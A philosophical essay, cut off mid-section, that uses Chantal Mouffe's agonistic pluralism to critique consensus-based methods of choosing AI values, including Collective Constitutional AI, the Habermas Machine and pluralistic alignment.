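# Chantal Mouffe's agonistic pluralism as a critique of consensus-based AI alignment

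## Mouffe's argument that democracy needs conflict

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values, which includes choosing those values. The choice is as much a political problem as a technical one. Engineers can train a language model to grant some requests and refuse others, but people disagree about which to refuse, often for religious or moral reasons that no experiment will settle. A company that decides alone has no obvious authority over everyone who uses its product. A principle that people with opposed moral views all accept does not seem to be imposed on anyone, so many proposals aim for agreement. The philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public proposed and voted on. The Habermas Machine,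 a Google DeepMind system, drafts statements that a divided group can support.

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist at the University of Westminster, rejects the ideal of agreement that such proposals draw on. She argues that democracy cannot get rid of conflict and should give it a legitimate form. She calls this position agonistic pluralism, from the Greek *agon*, a contest. She set it out in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and, more briefly, in the essay *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), and returned to it in *On the Political* (2005). She writes about parties, parliaments and citizens, so applying her argument to AI extends it.

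### Two traditions under one name

Mouffe's argument starts from the view that "liberal democracy" combines two traditions. The liberal tradition stands for the rule of law, human rights and individual liberty, while the democratic tradition stands for equality, popular sovereignty and the idea that the people who govern and the people they govern are the same. She sees their union as the result of bitter historical struggles rather than logical necessity, and they can still conflict. For example, if a majority votes to cap rents and a court strikes down the cap because it takes landlords' property, the court has put an individual right above the will of the people.

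Mouffe does not think this tension dooms the system. Politicians, judges and voters negotiate it case by case, and in her view this negotiation makes up much of democratic politics. But she rules out a final, rational ranking of the two.

John Rawls (1921–2002) and Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the philosophers behind the two main schools of deliberative democracy, both thought they could reconcile the traditions. Habermas held that rights and self-government are "co-original", meaning that citizens govern themselves in order to protect their rights and need rights in order to govern themselves. He complained that Rawls made self-government a mere means to private liberty. The philosopher Charles Larmore made the opposite complaint about Habermas, that he valued individual rights because they make self-government possible. Mouffe accepts both complaints and concludes that Rawls and Habermas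 each put one tradition first while believing they had put neither first.

### The claims under attack

Mouffe agrees with deliberative democrats on many points, including their rejection of the "aggregative" model of Joseph Schumpeter and Anthony Downs, in which parties compete for votes and politics amounts to adding up private preferences. Deliberative democrats want free and equal citizens to reach decisions by reasoning together. Mouffe disagrees with them about what that reasoning can achieve.

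Rawls separated a private realm, where citizens hold irreconcilable religious and moral doctrines, from a public realm, where they can still reach an overlapping consensus by endorsing the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Political power is legitimate, he wrote, when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse". Habermas objected that the word "reasonably" already assumes disputed ideas about rationality and truth, and Mouffe agrees. On this view, the boundary of the public realm is itself a product of the dispute that Rawls wanted to keep in the private realm.

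Habermas tried to rely on procedure instead of a list of principles. In what he called the ideal speech situation, everyone may take part and question any assertion, or the rules of the discussion itself, without coercion. He did not expect reason to settle questions about the good life, and he left bargaining between interest groups to compromise. But he thought fundamental political questions, like moral ones, have answers that people can reach rationally and that hold across contexts. Mouffe agrees with Rawls's reply that no procedure is free of substantive commitments. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people can follow a rule together only if they already agree, in practice, on how to apply it, and that this agreement comes from a shared way of living. A supposedly neutral procedure therefore already reflects some group's way of living.

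Mouffe reads both men as trying to set aside a domain that the pluralism of values does not reach, where a consensus could leave nobody out. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, describes her objection as ontological, meaning that it concerns what social life is made of. The kind of conflict she has in mind would remain even if people had better manners or more time for discussion.

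### Schmitt's premise without Schmitt's conclusion

That view of conflict comes largely from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt defined the political by the distinction between friend and enemy, and he accused liberals of always evading the political by retreating into either ethics or economics. Mouffe thinks the accusation is accurate for her own time. She argues that the aggregative model treats politics as a market and the deliberative model treats it as a branch of morality.

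Mouffe rejects the conclusions Schmitt drew from the premise. He believed that liberal democracy was doomed because liberalism and democracy contradict each other, and that a people must be homogeneous to rule itself. Mouffe answers that a society can live with the contradiction, and that opposed camps can share a state if they change how they regard each other.

Mouffe brings this into her own theory by distinguishing "the political" from "politics". "The political" is the ever-present possibility of antagonism in human relations, and "politics" is the set of practices and institutions that try to create order under that threat. Politics always involves forming an "us", which requires a "them". For Mouffe, the democratic question is how to draw that distinction in a way compatible with pluralism.

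From here she reaches her best-known claim, that every consensus excludes. Someone has to end the discussion with a decision that shuts out other options, and that decision reflects who held power at the time. If the resulting social order lasts, people stop noticing the power and exclusion it rests on and come to see it as natural or neutral. Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau, her co-author on *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), called this hegemony. She describes a consensus as the "temporary result of a provisional hegemony". Demirci (2026), in *Consensus and Agonism in Democratic Theory*, traces her whole disagreement with Habermas to this point. Habermas derived legitimacy from public reasoning, whereas Mouffe thinks a group gains it by getting its own values accepted as everyone's, and keeps it only as long as that acceptance lasts.

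In Mouffe's argument, "excludes" can refer to options or to people. Every decision excludes options, which is close to a truism, but it does not follow that every decision excludes people. A committee that unanimously picks one of two meeting dates has dropped a date without wronging anyone. Mouffe's case is strong when dropping an option means overruling the group that holds it, and the winners then describe the result as what any reasonable person would want. A critic who uses her claim against a particular consensus therefore has to show which group was overruled.

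### Enemies, adversaries and a rent cap

Because Mouffe regards conflict as permanent, she wants democracy to turn antagonism into agonism. Antagonism is conflict between enemies who deny each other's legitimacy, while agonism is conflict between adversaries. An adversary is "somebody whose ideas we combat" but whose right to defend them we accept. Mouffe distinguishes adversaries from the competitors of liberal theory, who merely want the same prize. Adversaries disagree about what liberty and equality mean, and argument can't be relied on to resolve the disagreement. She thinks a person who comes to accept an adversary's position has changed political identity, and she compares this to a conversion, as Thomas Kuhn did with scientists who adopt a new paradigm. Adversaries often compromise, but she regards compromises as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation".

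Suppose a town council proposes a rent cap. The dispute is antagonistic if tenants want landlords driven out of town, landlords want the tenants' union banned, and each side treats any vote it loses as stolen.

A council that hopes for deliberative agreement would bring landlords and tenants together and ask each group for reasons the other could accept. Landlords would explain what repairs cost, and tenants would explain what an eviction does to a child's schooling. They may settle on a rent cap that lets owners recover the cost of repairs. A follower of Habermas would leave the exact percentage to bargaining, but would want the principle behind it to rest on reasons that everyone affected could share.

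In an agonistic version, one party campaigns on the view that equality requires secure homes, and another on the view that liberty includes setting the price of one's own property. One party wins and passes its law. The losers obey the law but say it is wrong and campaign for its repeal.

The meeting and the election could produce the same cap, but an owner who still objects after the meeting risks looking unreasonable, whereas after the election they have only been outvoted. A reader of Mouffe would also ask who had no voice at the meeting. People still looking for a flat in the town were probably not invited. Someone who believes that nobody should profit from housing could attend and find their position already excluded, because the agenda covered only what percentage would be fair.

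Mouffe wants passion in this contest, expressed through parties and causes. As she reads them, deliberative democrats would keep it out of public life so that people can reason. She warns that when the main parties converge, citizens become apathetic or turn to identities that democratic institutions cannot handle. She later argued more specifically that the search for consensus weakens a society's ability to challenge extremism. The growth of the European far right fits this account, but it also fits several others, including economic ones. In her essay, Mouffe does not compare countries with more and less party convergence, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

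In Mouffe's agonism, adversaries must still share an allegiance to liberty and equality, or nothing would stop them from becoming enemies. She calls this a conflictual consensus because lasting disagreement remains over what the two words mean. Liberal conservatives, social democrats, neoliberals and radical democrats each try to make their own interpretation prevail. Unlike Rawls's citizens, who accept the same principles for different reasons, Mouffe's adversaries accept the same words but fight over the principles. In *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, a later text, she still classes people who reject the conflictual consensus as enemies.

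### Objections

Habermas's defenders say Mouffe attacks a position he did not hold. Odzuck (2024), in *Die Herausforderung der Demokratie im digitalen Zeitalter*, calls her critique of deliberative democracy a straw man. The objection has considerable merit. Habermas described purely communicative social relations as a "methodological fiction", treated actual agreements as provisional, and complained late in life that readers kept mistaking the ideal speech situation for something to put into practice. Deliberative theorists now widely accept that a good discussion can end in disagreement.

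Mouffe's essay, however, acknowledges that Habermas offered the ideal as a "regulative idea" which practical obstacles keep out of reach. She disagrees with him about what the obstacles are. Habermas took them to be empirical, in that people are short of time and cannot fully set their own interests aside. Mouffe argues that people can talk to each other only because they share particular ways of living, so removing these would make conversation impossible. Her argument answers the charge that she attacks a straw man, but it proves less than she needs, because Habermas's ideal still explains why a hearing at which a landlord cannot evict a tenant for speaking is better than one at which he can. Mouffe makes the same sort of comparison when she asks for forms of power "more compatible with democratic values".

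The political theorist Stephen White worries about what Mouffe kept from Schmitt. In the journal *Political Theory*, he calls the version of agonism that runs from Schmitt to Mouffe "imperializing". He argues that if the friend–enemy relation is basic to politics, it can override appeals to democratic norms just when people most need them, which he considers a serious fault at a time of insurgent white nationalism. He prefers the "tempered" agonism of William Connolly, who asks citizens to admit that even their deepest commitments are open to contest, and of Bonnie Honig, who holds that politics needs both settlements and challenges to them. But he finds that even Connolly and Honig say too little about equality, and he would add a principle of the moral equality of voice.

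Mouffe had already distinguished her view from Connolly's and Honig's in a footnote to the essay, where she wrote that they leave open the possibility that politics could one day become fully ethical, an optimism she does not share. *Chantal Mouffe y la superación de Carl Schmitt* (2019) defends her on Schmitt, arguing that she accepts his arguments against liberalism and still gets beyond him. The best reply to White along these lines is that "adversary" is itself a democratic norm, and that Mouffe limits which confrontations count as legitimate.

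It is hard to say where the norm comes from, since permanent antagonism is as compatible with civil war as with parliament. Fossen (2008), in *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, argues that pluralism alone cannot support an agonistic account of politics and that agonists need further normative commitments. Mouffe could readily accept this, since she describes allegiance to democracy as closer to a passionate commitment than to the conclusion of an argument. But then she has little to offer a person who lacks that commitment. Odzuck takes this criticism furthest, arguing that Mouffe cannot keep her promise to permit conflict and also limit its violence, because she has given up on reason as the way to resolve conflicts. White's objection survives in this form, because Mouffe's theory can guide democrats in how to treat each other but has no independent argument for being a democrat.

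*Chantal Mouffe on Liberalism's Compatibility With Democratic Politics*, an essay in the magazine Liberal Currents, argues that Laclau and Mouffe's radical democracy has no means of weighing rival claims to reach a decision. In its view, the theory can't explain why a society should respect differences of sexual orientation but not differences of inherited rank, which traditionalists also defend as part of who they are. The essay grants that Mouffe was right about technocratic consensus and the anger it would provoke. Her answer on decisions is clearer than this criticism suggests. In *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar* (2010), she describes rival projects that fight under procedures both sides accept, with votes deciding which one loses. Equality, as a shared principle, also gives citizens grounds to oppose inherited rank, though they will argue about how far it reaches.

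Someone still has to set the procedures, including who may vote, on which question, and by what majority. Mouffe can take parliaments and elections as given because the societies she writes about already have them. Odzuck argues that radical democracy treats institutions too simply, and this problem is worse where there are no inherited institutions. The users of an AI model, for example, are not an electorate and have no custom for deciding how large a majority should bind the rest. By Mouffe's own argument, no neutral answer exists, so whoever sets the rules takes a side.

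The last objection, a version of which the political theorist Andrew Knops has made, is that Mouffe's conflictual consensus is still a consensus. Agreement is evidently possible if adversaries share principles, and without shared principles it is hard to see what would turn enemies into adversaries. Mouffe replies that she has always accepted the need for some agreement, but denies that any agreement is both purely rational and free of exclusions. Her own is neither, since it rests on commitment and excludes some people as enemies.

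The reply is consistent, but it brings her closer to Rawls than her tone suggests. Rawls also expected people to disagree about how to apply shared principles, and his later work allowed for a family of liberal conceptions of justice instead of the single one he had once defended. Both theories also exclude some people, whom Rawls called unreasonable and Mouffe calls enemies. Mouffe insists that drawing this line is a political act, and that those who draw it must answer for it because they cannot pass it off as a requirement of reason or morality.

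## Collective Constitutional AI and the use of agreement to choose principles

Mouffe's demand for accountability applies to anyone who chooses principles for an AI system. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that researchers should not try to find the true morality and build it into machines. Even if a company found the correct moral theory, it could not convince everyone by evidence and argument because, as Rawls observed, reasonable people continue to disagree about value. A system built on the theory would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel instead looks for principles that are "widely held to be fair" and, adapting a phrase from Rawls, calls alignment a "political not metaphysical" problem.

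Gabriel describes three ways to find such principles. The first is an overlapping consensus, for which he thinks human rights are the best candidate, since people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have each found their own grounds for them. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or social position. Gabriel expects them to choose safety and perhaps human control, and possibly a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off. The third is social choice, the theory of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Software could continuously add up people's preferences, but theorists have proved that every consistent rule for combining them violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Alternatively, people could debate and vote on principles, which Gabriel thinks could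 make the result both well-argued and legitimate.

Mouffe's criticism of Rawls applies most easily to the overlapping consensus. Gabriel wants to include the "reasoned opinions of all who are willing to cooperate", so someone has to decide which opinions are reasoned and who is refusing to cooperate. On human rights, he points out that most people accept duties not to harm others, but those duties settle few questions. Rights to goods and services would guide an AI system in more cases, but fewer people support them. Agreement therefore shrinks as the principles settle more questions. Gabriel also asks whether words like "fairness" in existing AI ethics codes are "placeholders" that conceal disagreement. He treats this as a defect that more inclusive and concrete work might repair, whereas Mouffe expects such disagreement to last.

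The criticism has much less force against voting, since people who lose a vote can campaign to reverse it. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Gabriel wrote with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, lists Mouffe among Habermas's critics in a footnote. Its main proposal for political discussion is that chatbots should be civil, which at a minimum rules out insults, threats and deliberate sabotage of public debate, limits that adversaries in Mouffe's sense could accept.

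### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) cites Gabriel's call for a fair process as a rationale for its experiment. The team came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company could not track. They admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

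Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's, but cannot reply to one another. The organizers posted 21 seed statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant. For example, they classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything.

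The team then used Polis's standard method to sort participants by how they had voted. It places each person on a two-dimensional map, so that people with similar votes sit close together, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups. The team ranked every statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all opinion groups g

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. The score ranges from 0, when no one in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees.

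Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%. A statement that wins 95% of the large group and 60% of the small one scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement that wins 86% of both scores 0.74. The first has slightly more support overall, 88% to 86%, but the second ranks far higher.

The team worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Only the second statement in the example would pass. They chose 95 because Anthropic's own constitution for Claude contained that many, and they wanted to train on a similar list without changing their algorithms. They acknowledge that the threshold had no "true" reference point.

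The team merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", to produce a public constitution of 75 principles. In Constitutional AI, a model first learns from answers revised to fit the principles and then from an AI's judgments of which of two answers fits them better. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

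### Results from the trained model

The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. The models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories.

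OpinionQA compares a model's answers with those of Americans in opinion surveys. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. Principles chosen by the public could lead to this result, since people can hold strong views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

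An agonist need not object to a chatbot's reticence either, because Mouffe's contest is between citizens, who remain free to conduct it. But a model can be impartial only if something determines which questions have more than one side. The public model's answer to whether the moon landing was faked was no, with an explanation of the evidence, while the other model's answer took no position. The public model's answer to whether climate change is real began with a disclaimer that it does not judge such things, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that climate change is real.

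### Disputes that the filter removed

Huang and colleagues list two conflicting statements that failed for lack of agreement across the groups. Under one, the AI would put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under the other, it would put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. This conflict is close to the one Mouffe places at the center of democratic politics. A principle that the AI should respect rights to freedom and "universal equality" did pass. The constitution thus kept wording that both sides could accept and left out both statements about what should come first.

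The organizers raised the dispute themselves, since both rejected statements were their own seeds. They had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the final constitution. The other seven include support for democracy, priority for marginalized communities, and protection of free speech even when it is offensive. A participant's proposal not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion also failed because overall support was low.

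Selecting principles by agreement tends to remove disputes from the list of principles, but agonists object that the disputes remain in the model's behavior. Huang and colleagues say that they included each principle independently and left the trade-offs "up to the model". If a user asks whether a city should require vaccination, the model still has to balance liberty against collective welfare or avoid doing so. How it does this depends on its original training data, the feedback used to make it helpful, and how training combined 75 separate principles. The participants didn't vote on any of these three factors. Mouffe's idea of hegemony fits this part of the experiment best, because users could mistake the resulting balance for the public's choice.

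The organizers also chose to consult the American public, decided what was relevant, adopted the formula and took the length of the list from the company's document. They describe these decisions as subjective and published their data and code, so other people can criticize them or rerun the analysis. That partly meets Mouffe's demand for accountability, but participants still had no procedure for overturning a decision.

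The best reply to the objection is that there was little conflict to suppress. For each of the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares of people agreeing and disagreeing. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes. The index can miss a small, united opposition, since a statement that 80% support and 20% oppose scores only 0.4. The consensus scores do not have this weakness, and their median was 0.70. With two groups, this means about half the statements had at least 70% support in both, and an agonist has to accept that the filter did not create this agreement.

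It is less clear what people were agreeing to. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. AI agents represented simulated people in 1,000 discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To produce lasting disagreement, the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but the change of task suggests that a vote on general statements, in which nobody has to give anything up, is a poor test for conflict.

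Defenders can also point out that the score gives minorities a veto. A statement can never score higher than its support in the least favorable group, so in the example above the 20% group could block a principle that everyone else wanted. This protects minorities more than an ordinary majority vote does, and Mouffe accepts elections as a way to decide which side loses.

However, only groups that the clustering detects have a veto. Suppose a tenth of all participants oppose a statement and everyone else agrees with it. Suppose also that the opponents all fall within the 80% group because they vote like its other members on most questions. Support is then 87.5% in the large group and 100% in the small one, so the statement passes with a score of 0.875. A religious minority with one distinctive objection could easily be in this position. The veto can also only block principles, so a minority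 that needs a particular protection still has to persuade the majority to support it.

People outside the United States could not vote, although many of them use language models. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding harm or offense to people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures. The organizers offered participants a seed statement on respect for non-Western perspectives, but nothing close to it appears in the public constitution. Here the critic can identify the group that was excluded. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent everyone whom language models affect. A global vote would address this exclusion better than giving up on agreement would.

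### Other critics of consensus

Janet Connor, a scholar at Leiden University, criticizes Polis from the standpoint of linguistic anthropology. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that Polis's developers have changed the meaning of "consensus" from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that software finds in their votes. Connor warns that adding language models would create "illusions of consensus", generic statements cut off from the social conflicts behind them. The argument draws mainly on the developers' public statements and press coverage, but also on the experience of a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. The association's leader could see no substantive connection between the statements that the software presented as a consensus.

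That complaint matters less for a constitution than for a town trying to reach a decision, because a list of principles can be useful even if they have little to do with each other. It matters when two principles conflict, because votes on single statements don't rank them. Participants who had discussed the principles together might have said which they would give up first. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion between participants could have produced a more reflective result.

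In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov of the research group MINT examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and Constitutional AI. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods adequately justifies a controversial output or makes it politically legitimate. This claim is narrower than Mouffe's because it allows for legitimate agreement on other matters, and it identifies the gap in Collective Constitutional AI more precisely than a general attack on consensus does. Nearly everyone wants a model not to encourage self-harm, so the experiment gives a good reason to train for that, but it doesn't justify preferring one answer about liberty and collective welfare over another.

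*Value Alignment* (2024), an abstract for a conference at Hong Kong Baptist University, draws directly on Mouffe. It criticizes the field's reliance on consensus and proposes two alternatives, "agonistic value alignment" and an approach based on the Confucian idea of harmony. The abstract does not explain how an agonistic process would choose principles or what a model trained on them would do.

### OpenAI and the position in late 2026

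OpenAI started its own program in 2023, Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams grants to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave. In *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short*, the Odyssean Institute objects that the teams could only advise and compares the program to market research. It makes the related complaint that in Collective Constitutional AI, the public's principles shaped only part of the training and participants had to take the rest of the model as given. These objections are about power, so they would apply even if every participant had agreed.

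OpenAI later moved from testing methods to asking the public about its own rules. In August 2025 it reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages where the two differed. The survey gave the public more influence than the grants had, but OpenAI still decided which disagreements would lead to a change.

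As of late 2026, companies still write the main documents. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) compare Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude with the current one, whose primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell. The old version borrowed from outside sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the new one relies on Anthropic's own arguments. Beltoft and colleagues consider this a loss of legitimacy. On Mouffe's view, borrowing from the UN declaration would not make a constitution neutral either, and critics of the new version can at least see whose arguments they are opposing, though they cannot vote Anthropic out.

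Newer proposals try to involve more people or to record more of their disagreement. Anthis and colleagues tested AI agents as representatives of real people in a study with 746 participants. Most participants preferred to join the discussion themselves, but they liked being represented by an agent better than giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. In the simulations, agents gained influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, so a person's influence could depend on how well they prompt their agent.

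Beltoft and colleagues come closer to what an agonist would want, although they base legitimacy on Habermas. They propose a public constitution for a national AI model, with Denmark as the example, that marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is contested if informed people still disagree about it, the disagreement is over values rather than facts, and it divides identifiable groups. The constitution then includes a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing. The two clashing statements about liberty and the common good could both have been kept this way. Beltoft and colleagues want disagreement recorded partly because "a constitution that stores only winners cannot be audited for capture".

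A Mouffean would still object that Beltoft and colleagues treat commitments grounded in human rights as settled from the start, since adversaries disagree about what those rights require. It also matters who decides that a provision is contested. Beltoft and colleagues assign this decision to a committee of developers and citizens, which they have tested only in simulation, with 1,000 citizens and 50 committee seats. When developers held half the seats, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens acted in bad faith, and when developers held three quarters, it withstood them however many citizens did so. However, the simulation assumes that every developer acts in good faith, and with three quarters of the seats, developers could always outvote the citizens on the committee.

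## Language models that draft agreement or represent disagreement

Polis can only rank statements that somebody has already written, so Collective Constitutional AI had to leave out the ones that divided people. A language model can instead write a new statement that both sides might accept. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to do this, and *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it with 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers named it after Habermas because, in their summary, he held that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Their article also cites Mouffe, but only to acknowledge that people may still disagree after deliberating.

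### From five opinions to one statement

Groups of about five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, and the participants never communicate directly. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses each person's written opinion to predict how they would rank the statements. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

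The Schulze method compares statements two at a time. A statement wins if majorities rank it above every rival. Sometimes no statement wins this way, because one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The method then compares chains of these pairwise victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its weakest victory. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

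The machine repeats this procedure to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's winner. Each participant then writes a private critique of the winner. The machine uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to draft revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

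This rule protects minorities less than group-aware consensus does. Suppose three people in a group of five rank a statement first and the other two rank it last. The statement wins because it beats every rival three votes to two. If the two dissenters formed their own opinion group and both rejected the statement, its group-aware consensus score would be close to zero. In the Habermas Machine, any protection for a minority therefore has to come from the drafting and the critiques.

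### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, and the comparison covered only first drafts, with no critiques. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

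In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. To see whose views the statements reflected, the team converted each text into a numerical vector and located it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques the weight rose to 0.36, so the machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight in these small groups.

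The participants themselves, however, tended to move toward the majority position. Support for it grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while support for the minority position grew in 20% to 26%. The team measured division by the gap between the shares of a group agreeing and disagreeing with a position, with a wider gap meaning less division. The gap widened by about eight percentage points on average, but did not change among people who only read each other's opinions. Human mediators whose statements beat the machine's produced a similar effect, so the cause may be mediation in general.

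Eight points is a small change. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person switching to the majority moves the measure by 40 points, so the average effect amounts to one switch in every five discussions. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. About six groups in ten were still divided, although every group had a winning statement. In the study's virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, who were representative of the UK population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including prison numbers and asylum, but did not move on Brexit. These results fit Mouffe's expectation that disagreement lasts, since many people could endorse a shared text and still disagree about the issue.

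### Objections from Habermas, Berlin and Mouffe

The most detailed criticism of the Habermas Machine comes from Palomo Hernández, who argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that its designers misread Habermas. In 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He asked participants to be open to agreement while they argue, not to reach it. The machine always returns a statement and cannot report that the two sides are irreconcilable. Its participants never answer each other, so someone who changes position is not responding to an opponent's argument. They also had no say over the agenda, because a language model generated the questions from 175 examples written by the team, which then removed any questions that might provoke offensive comments.

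Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, makes a similar case in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that isolated people exchanging text with a machine are not deliberating at all, and points out that the study did not measure whether its participants came to respect each other more.

This criticism faults the machine for not being Habermasian enough, so letting participants talk to each other and set the agenda would answer much of it. Palomo Hernández mentions Mouffe only in passing and treats her views and Habermas's as complementary. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, raises a problem that conversation would not fix. Wichers builds on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values conflict permanently, and argues that the designers decided in advance whether agreement should be the goal. People who lose to an algorithm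 also lack the standing that the losing side in a democracy has to try to reverse a decision.

Objections based on Mouffe's own theory concern who takes part. The machine deals with individuals, whereas Mouffe's adversaries belong to parties and causes. Critics who draw on Mouffe call this depoliticizing and want deliberative projects to connect with parties, trade unions and social movements. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, similarly complain that deliberative approaches overlook organized factions competing for power. These objections would also apply to five strangers debating face to face.

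One can also apply Mouffe's idea of hegemony here, although none of these critics does so in detail. Outside judges thought the machine's statements were less likely than human ones to express the writer's own opinion. A text that seems to be nobody's opinion is harder to oppose than one from a known rival, and Sætra warns that people may stop examining statements they take to be neutral. The critique stage offers some reassurance, since participants criticized the statements and preferred the versions revised in response.

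The statements in the experiments were not binding, and Tessler and colleagues describe them as material for later proposals, so Palomo Hernández goes too far in writing that the machine treats its final statement as closed to further debate. The charge that the machine must produce agreement is partly right. It must produce a text, but the text may report a disagreement. Whether it does depends on the second model, which favors statements that people are likely to rank highly. If a group is split over the retirement age but would rather read about its shared concern for pensioners, the statement will probably be about that concern.

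### Mapping a conflict before a vote

The developers have since given more attention to reporting disagreement. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, including Iason Gabriel, suggest that the machine could write statements such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Citing Mouffe, they say it could highlight "legitimate areas of difference that the group collectively recognizes". A vote or a negotiation could follow. They also stress that anything the AI writes is only a proposal that participants may reject.

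Using a language model to describe a disagreement would meet part of Mouffe's objection, because nobody would have to pretend that the two sides agree. The developers have not tested this idea. It would also need a different measure of success, because the current system looks for statements that the group will endorse, and a description of a conflict should be accurate even if the group dislikes it. One possible test is whether each side accepts the description of its own position.

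A harder problem is that adversaries often disagree about what they disagree about. In the rent-cap dispute, a statement that everyone wants fair rents but disagrees on the percentage already favors the landlords over tenants who think nobody should profit from housing. If the whole group must recognize a description of the dispute as accurate, either side can keep a question out of it. The mediator could print both sides' descriptions, but then the group would not have collectively recognized either one. Parliaments also have to decide which question to vote on, but there the opposition can campaign to win control of the agenda. Tessler and colleagues (2026) leave open who should train and run an AI mediator.

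### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment research gives up the aim of a single agreed text and studies models that represent or adapt to several value systems. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralistic alignment in 2024. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) describes and criticizes all three. Each form would respond differently to the question of whether voting should be compulsory.

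Under Overton pluralism, a model presents a range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society treats as legitimate. Asked about compulsory voting, the model might say that it makes turnout more equal between rich and poor, that it takes away the freedom to abstain, and that fining non-voters may be acceptable if people can hand in a blank ballot. Someone has to decide whether the range also includes the views of an activist who boycotts elections because they lend legitimacy to the state, or of a person who would restrict the vote to property owners. Ratto and colleagues ask what counts as reasonable "and for whom", and add that listing answers separates opinions from the social positions that produce them.

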